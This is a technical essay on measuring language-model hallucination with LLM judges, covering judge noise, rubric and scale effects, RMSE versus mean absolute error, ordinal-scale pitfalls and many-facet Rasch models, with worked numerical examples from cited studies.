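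The method works only if the judge is about to write a digit. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, checked this for judges from the Qwen2.5 family and found that the total probability of the five digits was always at least 0.9997. The study compared judge scores with human ratings, and its main results were similar when it used the most likely score instead.

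Evaluators can't calculate expected scores if the judge's provider doesn't disclose the probabilities, and the formula treats the levels as equally spaced, which they may not be. Expected scores also make a perfect score harder to reach, since a judge that assigns 95% probability to a 5 and 5% to a 4 produces 4.95. Figures based on expected scores therefore aren't comparable with figures based on written scores.

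### Do scores follow the amount of hallucination?

Jing and colleagues ran an early test of this. They took 51 summaries of customer service conversations, each five sentences long, and replaced the sentences one by one with versions that GPT-4o had altered. In one series the altered sentences contradicted the conversation, and in the other they added outside information. The best-performing judge was GPT-4, which explained its reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 5. Its average scores were as follows:

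| Altered sentences | Contradictions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 1 of 5 (20%) | 3.23 | 4.13 |
| 2 of 5 (40%) | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 5 of 5 (100%) | 1.06 | 1.29 |

The paper's discussion of results swaps two of the level labels, describing a 2 as "very faithful" and a 4 as "very unfaithful". This is a slip, because the rubric in the judge's prompt runs from "highly inaccurate" at 1 to "highly accurate" at 5.

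The scores fell as the amount of hallucination rose, but not in proportion. The first contradiction lowered the score by 1.67 points and the second by 0.97, while the last three together lowered it by only 1.20. A summary with two false sentences out of five averaged 2.26, so a score near the middle of the scale doesn't mean that half of the text is wrong.

The rubric explains much of the difference in scores between contradictions and additions. A text gets a 4 if it has one minor unverifiable item that wouldn't harm the reader's experience, and a 3 if it has several. Most of the additions were probably harmless in this way, and summaries with one addition averaged 4.13 while those with two averaged 3.15, close to what the rubric prescribes. A single contradiction that would harm the reader's experience, such as a wrong price, should lower the score to 2. Yet summaries with one contradiction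 averaged 3.23, so GPT-4 must have overlooked some contradictions or considered them harmless. In another of the paper's datasets, it gave a 5 to a sentence stating that a card charge would not be dropped automatically, when the source stated that it would.

Other judges did much worse on the same summaries. Claude 3 Haiku gave an average of 4.65 when every sentence contradicted the conversation, and Llama-3.1-8B gave the unaltered summaries only 2.62. Current models are far more capable than these old, small ones, but the test is still worth repeating with any new judge. To adapt it for knowledge faithfulness, the evaluator could take answers that match the record and change one detail at a time.

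### Random variation and systematic shifts

A judge may give the same answer a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. This variation is random, and averaging several runs reduces it. Other influences push the score in the same direction on every run, so averaging does not remove their effect.

In Sunkavalli's study, each of twelve judges graded 977 Portuguese-language practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Variation between runs made up 7.8% of the total variance, a standard deviation of about 43 points, which averaging three runs reduces to about 25. Differences in severity between the judges made up 16.7%, a standard deviation of about 64 points, which averaging more runs would not reduce. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge.

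Consistent scores can still be wrong. To find a systematic shift, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the scores and check whether the scores change more than they do between identical runs.

#### Reversing the scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this test to the numbers in the rubric. They kept the descriptions of the levels but reversed the numbers, so that "excellent" was a 1 instead of a 5, and then converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. If a judge followed only the descriptions, its converted scores would match its scores on the ordinary rubric, apart from random variation. They measured that variation by running the ordinary rubric twice.

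On SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave the same score on 97.7% of repeats with the ordinary rubric. When the rubric was reversed, 80.8% of its scores matched, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. A similar share of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores matched after the reversal, 81.9%. But GPT-5.4 repeated its own scores only 86.2% of the time with the ordinary rubric, so the reversal lowered its match rate by only about 4 points. Without the repeated run, the two judges would have looked equally robust to the reversal.

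The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them.

These figures count how many scores changed, not how far or in which direction, so they don't show whether an RMSE would go up or down. Some judges may also have treated 1 as the worst score, as most scales do, even though it was the best score here. Still, the numbering of the scale affected most of these judges, and it should make no difference to a judge that follows the rubric.

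For six of the seven judges, the least affected criterion on SummEval was the summary's consistency with its source. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are more robust when they can check a text against a reference, although they found exceptions. This is encouraging for measuring knowledge faithfulness, where the judge similarly compares an answer with a record.

They also tried averaging the scores from both directions. This slightly improved agreement with the human ratings in 13 of 14 cases on the two benchmarks with graded ratings, but it took twice as much computation.

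#### Scoring several criteria at once

Evaluators often want to score an answer on several criteria, such as clarity, completeness and faithfulness, and scoring them all in one prompt saves money. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether the score for one criterion then depends on the other criteria in the prompt. The researchers compared scoring each criterion separately with scoring all of them together. They also varied the number and order of the criteria and added irrelevant ones from other conversations.

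When the researchers repeated the same prompt with different random seeds, each judge gave the same result at least 98% of the time. But when they compared separate and joint scoring, Qwen3-32B, one of the judges, gave the same verdict on every criterion for only 36% of the medical conversations in HealthBench. Many conversations had ten criteria, and a single changed verdict counted as a mismatch, so agreement on individual verdicts was higher, at 89%. On FLASK, which has three criteria scored from 1 to 5, that agreement was only 70%.

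In one example from FLASK, the judge Qwen3-14B gave an answer a 3 for factuality when it scored that criterion alone, describing the answer as accurate but lacking a citation. When it scored three criteria together, it gave the answer a 2 for factuality, describing it as offering no evidence at all. The comprehension score rose from 3 to 4.

The interference also grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores differed by an average of 0.20 with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

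Sunkavalli found a related problem called halo, in which a general impression of an essay influences all of its sub-scores. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo in the judges tested. Both studies support giving knowledge faithfulness its own prompt. An evaluator who adds a second criterion partway through a project should rescore the earlier answers, because the old and new scores may not be comparable.

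#### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Human raters often avoid the highest and lowest scores, and some judges appear to do the same. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied this using a medical test in which patients draw a clock. They had several models score 597 drawings, about 100 for each score from 0 to 5, and compared the results with the human scores.

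GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. The scores moved inward by one step at each end rather than piling up at the midpoint. GPT-5 did use the top score, but it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one, compared with 26 of those that deserved a 4.

Some errors towards the middle of the scale are unavoidable, because a wrong score for a perfect drawing can only be too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. Part of that gap may reflect GPT-5's lower overall accuracy.

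Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt helped mostly at the top of the scale. GPT-5 recognised 52% of the perfect drawings, up from 22%, and 41% of the worst ones, up from 35%. Removing the medical vocabulary, in case it was making the model cautious, made the scores less accurate.

These were images, and the effect may be weaker when a judge compares two pieces of text. In Jing and colleagues' test, GPT-4 used both ends of the scale, with averages of 4.90 for unaltered summaries and 1.06 for fully contradictory ones. But a judge with GPT-5's tendency would give many fully faithful answers a 4, making the rated model appear to have faults it doesn't have. The evaluator can check for this by including answers copied directly from the record, which should all get a 5.

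### An example from alignment research

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, uses judge scores to test the suspicion that teaching a model new facts also encourages it to guess. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. They then asked it 20 questions and collected ten answers to each. GPT-4.1-mini scored all 200 answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more hallucination, and the researchers reported the mean.

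They used this score to compare two ways of reducing hallucination: steering the model while it answers, as in the *HACK* study, and steering it during training, which is called preventative steering. When strong enough, both returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20. But the model's accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% after ordinary training to 37% with steering during answering and 79% with preventative steering.

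A mean of 20 doesn't show how often the model hallucinated. It could come from 40 answers that scored 100 and 160 that scored 0, or from 200 answers that all scored 20. The comparison between methods is easier to interpret than the mean, because the same judge scored every version of the model on the same questions. If the judge was too harsh or too lenient, that would have affected all the versions in much the same way. However, the 200 answers covered only 20 questions, so the result could depend on which questions the researchers chose.

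## What root mean square error does to the scores

The last step combines the scores into one number, the root mean square error (RMSE). Because RMSE squares each error before averaging, it distinguishes a few severe hallucinations from many mild ones better than an ordinary mean, which can be the same for both.

### The two formulas

Suppose the judge has rated *n* answers from 1 to 5, and *s*ᵢ is its score for answer *i*. The answer's shortfall is 5 − *s*ᵢ, and RMSE from the top score is:

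$$\text{RMSE from the top score} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(5 - s_i)^2}$$

On a five-level scale, root mean square error measured from the highest score runs from 0 to 4. Some judges use scales on which a high score is bad, so the evaluator has to measure from the lowest score instead. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini rates the severity of hallucinations on five levels, with the highest score marking the most severe.

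RMSE against human scores replaces the 5 with *h*ᵢ, a human rating of the same answer:

$$\text{RMSE against human scores} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - h_i)^2}$$

This is the usual meaning of RMSE in research on judges. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measures a judge's consistency by applying the same formula to two sets of its scores, given under different conditions. RMSE from the top score seems to be rare in published work.

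### Two models with the same mean

Imagine that a judge rates ten answers from each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Ten 4s | Seven 5s, one 3, two 1s |
| Mean score | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 10 × 1 = 10 | 4 + 16 + 16 = 36 |
| Mean squared shortfall | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| RMSE from the top score | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Under the example rubric, Model A's main answer always matches its knowledge, but it gets a minor detail wrong each time. Model B's answers are usually perfect, but two in ten flatly contradict its own knowledge.

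To see where the difference comes from, write *d*ᵢ for each shortfall and *d̄* for their mean. Each shortfall equals *d̄* plus a deviation, *d*ᵢ − *d̄*. Squaring that sum and averaging over all the answers produces three terms, but the middle one contains the average deviation, which is always zero. This leaves:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2 = \bar{d}^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2$$

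The last term is the variance of the scores, so the mean squared shortfall is 1 + 0 for Model A and 1 + 2.6 for Model B.

RMSE combines the average shortfall with the spread, and a reader can't separate the two from the RMSE alone. An RMSE of 1.00 could come from ten 4s, with a mean of 4.0, or from fifteen 5s and a single 1, with a mean of 4.75. The mean and the RMSE can also rank models differently. A third model with nine 5s and one 1 has a mean of 4.6, which is better than Model A's, but an RMSE of 1.26, which is worse.

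### Squared or absolute errors

The main alternative is the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. No answer can score above 5, so the MAE from the top score is 5 minus the mean score and gives no information beyond the mean. It is 1.0 for both models.

Squaring the errors makes one answer that scores a 1 count as much as sixteen answers that score a 4, instead of four. The heavier weight makes sense if one invented drug dose does more harm than a dozen wrong middle names. *Judging the Judges* (2018), a study of gymnastics judges, also uses squared errors because they give outliers more weight. But it divides each error by the typical error for a performance of that quality, so that judges aren't penalized when a routine is hard to mark. Evaluators of language models could do something similar for questions on which judges often disagree.

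However, a few scores can dominate the RMSE, including scores that the judge got wrong. If the judge misreads one of Model A's answers and gives it a 1, the RMSE rises from 1.00 to 1.58, while the MAE rises only from 1.0 to 1.3. It is therefore worth having a person read the lowest-scoring answers before publishing an RMSE. The sixteen-to-one ratio comes from how the rubric numbers its levels and does not measure harm.

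Researchers in other fields have argued over the same choice. Cort Willmott and Kenji Matsuura recommended MAE in the journal *Climate Research* in 2005, arguing that RMSE mixes the average error with the spread of the errors. Tianfeng Chai and Roland Draxler defended RMSE in 2014, arguing that it suits normally distributed errors and that one measure is seldom enough. Their defence is more convincing for RMSE against human scores, where errors can be positive or negative, than for RMSE from the top score. Shortfalls from the top score are never negative, and for a good model most are zero, so they are far from normally distributed.

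*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. It suggests RMSE for continuous numbers and the share of exact matches for categories and ranks. Exact matching avoids subtracting ordinal scores, but it counts a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the correct score is 5, which discards a lot of information.

### The closest published measure

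For *Response drift across frontier large language models*, which reports an ordinary average instead of an RMSE, 47 people each rated ten models' answers to the same 62 questions, for a total of 29,140 ratings. A 5 meant that the answer captured all the key elements of an expert's reference answer, and a 1 meant that it had no meaningful alignment with the reference. The study converts each rating into a percentage:

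$$\text{deviation} = \frac{5 - \text{rating}}{4}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average deviation, 47.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 49.4%. The other eight models were between 77.6% and 80.5%. An average deviation of 47.0% means an average rating of 3.1. The raters didn't count dimensions, so the two lowest figures don't support the paper's interpretation that those models deviated on about half of the "assessed dimensions". The 47.0% figure also doesn't mean that the answers were false, because a good answer can differ from one expert's version.

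The decomposition shows roughly what squaring would have changed. Average deviation varied between questions, with a standard deviation of 17.6 percentage points for Claude and 26.0 for Gemini. Squaring each question's average deviation, taking the mean and then the square root gives about 50.2% for Claude and 55.8% for Gemini. The gap between them grows from 2.4 points to 5.6 because Gemini's results varied more between questions. Squaring the individual ratings would also include disagreement between raters, which would raise both figures.

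### How judge noise raises the result

Random errors in the judge's scores tend to cancel out in a mean. They don't cancel in an RMSE, because squaring makes every error positive. If the errors average zero and are independent of the answers' true scores, their variance simply adds to the mean squared shortfall:

$$\text{measured RMSE} \approx \sqrt{(\text{true RMSE})^2 + (\text{standard deviation of the noise})^2}$$

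Suppose a model's true RMSE is 0.5 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. The measured RMSE is then about √(0.25 + 0.49) = 0.86. A better model with a true RMSE of 0.3 would measure about 0.76, so the noise also halves the apparent difference between the two. If the evaluator switches to a less noisy judge, both models will seem to improve.

Averaging three runs per answer would lower the RMSE from 0.86 to about 0.64. The evaluator can also estimate the noise and subtract it. If the judge scores every answer twice, half the mean squared difference between the runs estimates the noise variance. Here that would be about 0.49, and subtracting it from the squared RMSE of 0.74 leaves 0.25, the square of the true RMSE.

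This correction assumes that the noise averages zero, which can't be true at the top of the scale, where any mistake lowers the score. Suppose a judge correctly scores answers that deserve a 5 nine times out of ten and gives them a 4 otherwise. A perfectly faithful model would then have an RMSE of about 0.32 instead of 0. Averaging the judge's scores over many runs could only reduce this to 0.10, because the average score would still be 4.9. This floor can be measured for a given judge by having it score answers copied from the record.

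At the bottom of the scale, mistakes can only raise scores, so noise can make a very poor model look slightly better. Most models that people compare are nearer the top. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores from 12 judges without reference answers clustered near the top. Responses GPT-4 preferred often got more than 8 out of 10, but those it rejected scored only slightly lower. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of cases, partly because of ties. When scores are this close together, even a little noise can hide a real difference. A judge with a record to check against may spread its scores more.

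### Scales of different lengths

An RMSE of 1.00 is a quarter of the largest possible RMSE on a scale from 1 to 5, but a ninth of it on a scale from 1 to 10. Dividing the RMSE by the difference between the top and bottom scores gives a value from 0 to 1 on either scale. Model A's RMSE becomes 0.25 and Model B's becomes 0.47.

This fixes the units, but it doesn't make the results comparable, because a judge may use two scales differently. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had 17 judges score answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and again on a scale with a shifted range. After normalisation to 100 points, the two scores for an answer differed by an average of 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7-Plus, but 56.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's average scores for correct and incorrect answers also differed by only 11.2 points, compared with 75.1 for GPT-5.4.

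A longer scale isn't necessarily more precise. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that judges agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale. Using the same scale for every model in the comparison is safest.

### Small samples

Because rare low scores have a large influence on RMSE, an estimate from a small sample can be very uncertain. Evaluators often measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the existing scores, allowing repeats, and recalculate the RMSE. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval.

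For Model B's ten scores, that interval runs from 0 to 2.83. The lower end is 0 because nearly 3% of the new samples contain only 5s. With 100 answers scored in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 1.5 to 2.2.

Model A's interval of 1.00 to 1.00 is misleadingly precise. The bootstrap only resamples observed scores, and none of Model A's are low. If a model contradicts itself badly in 2% of its answers, a sample of 50 will miss every such case 36% of the time, and the interval will not reflect them. A narrow interval from a small sample with no low scores is therefore weak evidence against rare, severe errors.

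If there are several ratings or answers per question, the evaluator should resample whole questions, because 47 ratings of one question give little information about performance on other questions. The response-drift study did this and got intervals of 42.7% to 51.4% for Claude and 42.9% to 55.8% for Gemini. Claude's interval lies almost entirely within Gemini's.

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can resample the questions and calculate the difference between the models each time. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used this paired method on 30 cases in which the supplied material covered only part of the question. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, one model led by 0.10 on the study's accuracy score, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the difference was −0.02, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.08. The intervals account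 for the choice of questions but not the choice of judge, and changing the judge here removed the lead.

### Measuring the judge against people

*A High Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used RMSE against human scores to choose a judge for answers that mix text and pictures. People scored 9,600 test answers from 0 to 5 on four criteria. Three general-purpose models had RMSEs between 0.81 and 1.20, depending on the criterion. After training on 38,400 human-scored examples, two of them had RMSEs between 0.54 and 0.72.

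Since RMSE is sensitive to outliers, Feng and colleagues also reported how often a judge came within one point of the human score, which was 86.5% of the time for GPT-4o and 95.4% for the best trained judge. They also published the full distribution of errors, which shows how much large errors affect RMSE. When GPT-4o rated the text of answers from a model called Anole, it was off by at least two points in 19% of cases. Those cases made up 74% of the total squared error and 55% of the total absolute error.

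A low RMSE can also mean that the answers were easy to score. On the same criterion, GPT-4o's error distribution gives an RMSE of 1.15 for Anole's answers but 0.67 for those from a system that combined GPT-4o with the image generator DALL-E 3. In a separate test of that system, the human scores for text averaged 4.05 with a variance of 0.37. A judge that gave all of those answers a 4 without reading them would have had an RMSE of about 0.61. Evaluators should therefore compare a judge's RMSE with what a constant score would achieve.

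#### Grading mathematics

The choice of judge made a large difference in *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of high-school exam solutions. Four models and human experts graded the same 224 solutions written by students and 224 written by language models. They scored each solution out of the marks available for the problem, which was 14 in the paper's worked cases. The study reports mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of RMSE. The table adds RMSE, which is easier to interpret because it is in marks.

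| Judge | MSE, model-written solutions | RMSE in marks | MSE, student solutions | RMSE in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 1.19 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 1.60 | 5.28 | 2.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 2.67 | 7.57 | 2.75 |

Two human graders who independently marked 50 of the student solutions had an MSE of only 0.18, or an RMSE of 0.42 marks, so the marking scheme wasn't especially ambiguous. The judges also did worse on students' work than on text written by models, so a judge's error on one kind of answer may not carry over to another.

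Individual solutions visibly affected these figures. Gemini 3 Pro gave 11 marks to one student solution that deserved 2. The model identified the algebra mistake but still gave credit for the steps that followed. That solution contributes 81 to the sum of squared errors, about 12% of the total for all 224 solutions.

The published figures for Qwen 3.5 Plus contain another example, probably by accident. The paper's list of errors on model-written solutions includes an error of at least ten marks. That error would make the MSE at least 1.8, but the paper reports 1.42. The reported value fits the rest of the list, so the calculation may have left that solution out.

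#### Bias and scatter

The decomposition also applies to RMSE against human scores. The mean squared difference equals the squared bias (the average difference) plus the variance of the differences. A judge that always scores one point too low has an RMSE of 1.00, as does a judge that scores half of the answers one point too high and the rest one point too low. Adding a point to every score would completely correct the first judge, but no constant adjustment would reduce the second judge's RMSE.

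In *ADAPTS*, a paper on a system that rates depression and anxiety from clinical interviews, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting MAE or RMSE together with a test for bias, because calibration may remove a steady offset, while large outliers may be a sign of hallucination or brittle reasoning. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports bias alongside MAE, and also compares the spread of the judge's scores with that of the human scores to detect judges that avoid the ends of the scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports bias and MAE separately for different prompts and rating scales.

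A judge's RMSE against human scores also limits how much the judge can distort a model's RMSE from the top score. The same rule applies to distances on a map. If two towns are 10 km apart, their distances from a third town can't differ by more than 10 km. Suppose a model's RMSE from the top score is 1.00 using the judge's scores, and the judge's RMSE against human scores on the same answers is 0.54. Using human scores, the model's RMSE from the top score would be between 0.46 and 1.54. It would be about 0.84 if the judge's errors averaged zero and were unrelated to the human scores. It would be near 0.46 only if the judge was consistently too harsh, and near 1.54 only if the judge was consistently too lenient.

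## Why arithmetic on ordered categories can mislead

Computing an RMSE assumes equal steps between the judge's scores, but the rubric only puts the levels in order. The distances between levels depend on the numbers used to label them, and using different numbers in the same order can change which model ranks higher.

### Ordinal and interval scales

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how freely one can change their numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as his example of mineral hardness, one can make any change that keeps the order. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, so one can only multiply every number by the same positive constant and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

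A statistic suits a scale if it remains meaningful under every relabelling the scale permits. The median suits an ordinal scale because the middle answer stays in the middle under any relabelling that keeps the levels in order. The mean and the RMSE from the top score need an interval scale because they depend on the distances between levels. Relabelling the levels 1 to 5 as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 multiplies every RMSE by 25 and doesn't change the ranking of models, but a relabelling with uneven gaps may change it.

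In the example rubric for knowledge faithfulness, an answer drops from 5 to 4 if a minor detail contradicts the record, and from 3 to 2 if the main answer is wrong rather than an important detail. Subtracting scores treats these two drops as equal. Squaring relies on the same assumption when it gives a 1 sixteen times the weight of a 4, because it counts a 1 as four steps from the top score and a 4 as one step.

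### Reversing a ranking without changing a score

Model A has ten 4s, and Model B has seven 5s, one 3 and two 1s. The shortfalls change, but the judge's scores and the order of the levels stay the same.

| Shortfall for scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | RMSE, Model A | RMSE, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0, 3, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | 3.00 | 2.10 |

A looks much better than B when the steps between scores are equal, but B looks much better under the second set of shortfalls, which puts most of the distance between a 5 and a 4. An evaluator might choose the second set if they considered any contradiction a serious fault and its size mostly unimportant.

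If the recoding keeps a 5 at 0 and a 1 at 4, A keeps its lead as long as the shortfall for a 4 is below about 1.9, and always loses it above about 2.2. In between, the result depends on the value for a 3. So the ranking flips when one wrong minor detail is treated as roughly half as far from perfect as a flat contradiction. Most people using the example rubric would probably put it closer to perfect than that, which makes A's lead defensible. But this defence depends on their view of how serious the faults are, and the judge's scores provide no evidence for that view.

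### When the spacing cannot matter

Some rankings stay the same under every recoding that keeps the levels in order. This happens when one model's share of answers at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one level. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. The table also includes a Model C, with nine 5s and one 1.

| Share of answers scoring at least | Model A | Model B | Model C |
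|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

C dominates B, so B cannot rank ahead of C under any choice of shortfalls. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has more answers at 5 and A has more at or above every lower level. The same is true of A and C.

To see why the rule works, let *w*ₖ be the extra penalty for dropping from level *k* to the level below. An answer that scores a 3 then pays *w*₅ for missing the top level and *w*₄ for missing the next. Averaging over all answers gives:

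$$\text{mean penalty} = \sum_{k=2}^{5} w_k \times (\text{share of answers scoring below } k)$$

The penalties *w*ₖ can't be negative, so if one model's share below each level is no larger than another's, its mean penalty can't be larger either. RMSE is the square root of a mean penalty, so it ranks models in the same order as that mean. If each model has the smaller share below some level, as with A and B, an evaluator can put either model ahead by assigning nearly all the penalty to a step where that model does better.

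*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking for dominance before comparing averages of any kind. In one example, a survey of more than 11,000 Americans about the response to Covid-19, Donald Trump got more ratings of "excellent" than state officials did (24% against 21%), but also far more ratings of "poor" (32% against 8%). Neither set of ratings dominated the other, so it made little sense to ask who had the better ratings overall. Splitting the respondents by party resolved the problem, since Trump's ratings dominated among Republicans and the officials' ratings dominated among Democrats. When neither of two models' scores dominates the other's, an evaluator could similarly separate questions about well-known facts from questions about obscure ones.

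Shares can also cross by chance. When Schnuerch and colleagues divided the survey counts by ten, the evidence against dominance fell from overwhelming to about 8 to 1.

### Errors from treating ratings as measurements

Psychologists have the same problem with Likert items, which ask people to rate a statement on a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at every article in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". All of those that analysed ordinal data treated it as metric, that is, as evenly spaced numbers. They show that this can cause three kinds of error: false alarms, where the averages differ although the underlying groups do not; misses, where a real difference disappears; and inversions, where the averages come out in the wrong order.

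Arithmetic on ordinal scores can mislead even when the steps between scores are equal. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain in a tutorial on ordinal statistics that groups may also differ in how much they vary, and that averages can hide this. In the following imaginary case, the steps are even. The underlying faithfulness of each model's answers is normally distributed, and the judge rounds each answer's value to the nearest whole score. Any value above 4.5 gets a 5, however far above it lies.

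| | Underlying average | Underlying standard deviation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.84 |
| Model E | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.23 |
| Model F | 5.5 | 2.0 | 4.44 |

D and E have the same underlying average, but D scores higher because the top of the scale limits the scores of E's best answers and not its worst. This difference in scores is a false alarm. There is also an inversion, because D scores higher than F even though F's underlying average is better. RMSE gives the same wrong order, with 0.40 for D and 1.13 for F.

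Whether the order is wrong depends on what the evaluator wants to know. F is better if the goal is to estimate the underlying average. But about 2.3% of F's answers score 1, compared with practically none of D's, so someone worried about severe hallucinations has good reason to prefer D. Such inversions are most damaging when a rating stands in for something hidden, such as happiness, and matter less when each level of a rubric describes a fault that users will encounter.

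### The many-facet Rasch model

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that leaderboards should stop averaging judge scores. They cite Liddell and Kruschke for the claim that treating ordinal scores as interval data "produces systematic inversions", though Liddell and Kruschke found only that it can produce them. For scores on a scale, they propose the many-facet Rasch model, which examiners developed for tests, such as essays, whose results depend on the marker.

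The method estimates how likely each score is compared with the one below it. For language model *n*, question *i*, judge *j* and score *k*, the standard form of the equation is:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. It is zero when the two scores are equally likely and positive when the higher one is more likely. The terms on the right are:

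- **Ability, *θ*ₙ.** This is the quantity of interest. In the four-step recipe, it would be the rated model's tendency to give answers that match its own knowledge.
- **Item difficulty, *δ*ᵢ.** A difficult question is one on which models generally get low scores.
- **Rater severity, *α*ⱼ.** A severe judge gives lower scores than other judges to the same answers, and a lenient judge gives higher ones.
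- **Thresholds, *τ*ₖ.** Each threshold sets how hard it is to get a score of *k* rather than *k* − 1. The data determine the thresholds, so the steps don't have to be equal.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5, a question has a difficulty of 0.5, the judge has a severity of 0 and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 0.5. The log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a 5 is about 1.65 times as likely as a 4. If a judge with a severity of 1 scores the same answer, the log-odds fall to −0.5 and a 5 is only 0.61 times as likely as a 4, so the more probable of the two scores changes from 5 to 4.

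The Rasch model can reveal patterns that agreement statistics miss. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, describes two essay markers who gave the same score to only two of 20 essays. Their weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.00, which means no agreement beyond chance. But one marker had given the higher score in 17 of the 20 cases, so much of the disagreement was a steady difference in severity. The model can adjust for that difference and produce a "fair score", the score that a marker of average severity would have given.

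#### What the Rasch model does not fix

The Rasch model cannot separate Model A from Model B. John Michael Linacre, who set out the model in 1989, notes in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* that the raw scores are "sufficient statistics" for the ability estimates. This means that if every model answers the same questions and faces the same judges, its ability estimate depends only on its total score. A and B both total 40 points, so they get the same estimate. Under these conditions, the Rasch model ranks models exactly as their mean scores do and therefore would not undo any of the inversions that Katoch and colleagues want to avoid. It has an advantage over mean scores when some models have faced harsher judges or harder questions than others.

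Katoch and colleagues tested their proposal in a simulation with 30 models, where it recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than simple averaging did. But they combined the ordinal scores with head-to-head comparisons and corrected for several biases at once, so the result doesn't show how much the thresholds contributed. They also applied the method to a real benchmark, but didn't report the threshold estimates.

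*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) estimated thresholds for language models by having nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate 5,990 social media comments on a ten-item questionnaire about hate speech. The thresholds rose in order for items such as sentiment and respect, but had no overall order for the items on dehumanising language, violence and genocide. If the threshold for a 5 is lower than the threshold for a 4, no level of ability makes a 4 the most likely score, and the scale effectively has fewer levels than the rubric describes. Agreement between the models was high even for the item on violence, so it didn't reveal the disordered thresholds. The usual remedy is to merge levels, so an evaluator who found the same pattern in faithfulness scores could replace the five levels with three or four.

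A judge may also leave some levels unused. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that if a judge gives only scores of 3, 4 and 5, a related method can estimate only two thresholds instead of four. The spacing at the bottom of the scale, where the severe hallucinations are, then remains unknown. This is a risk when most of the answers being evaluated are good.

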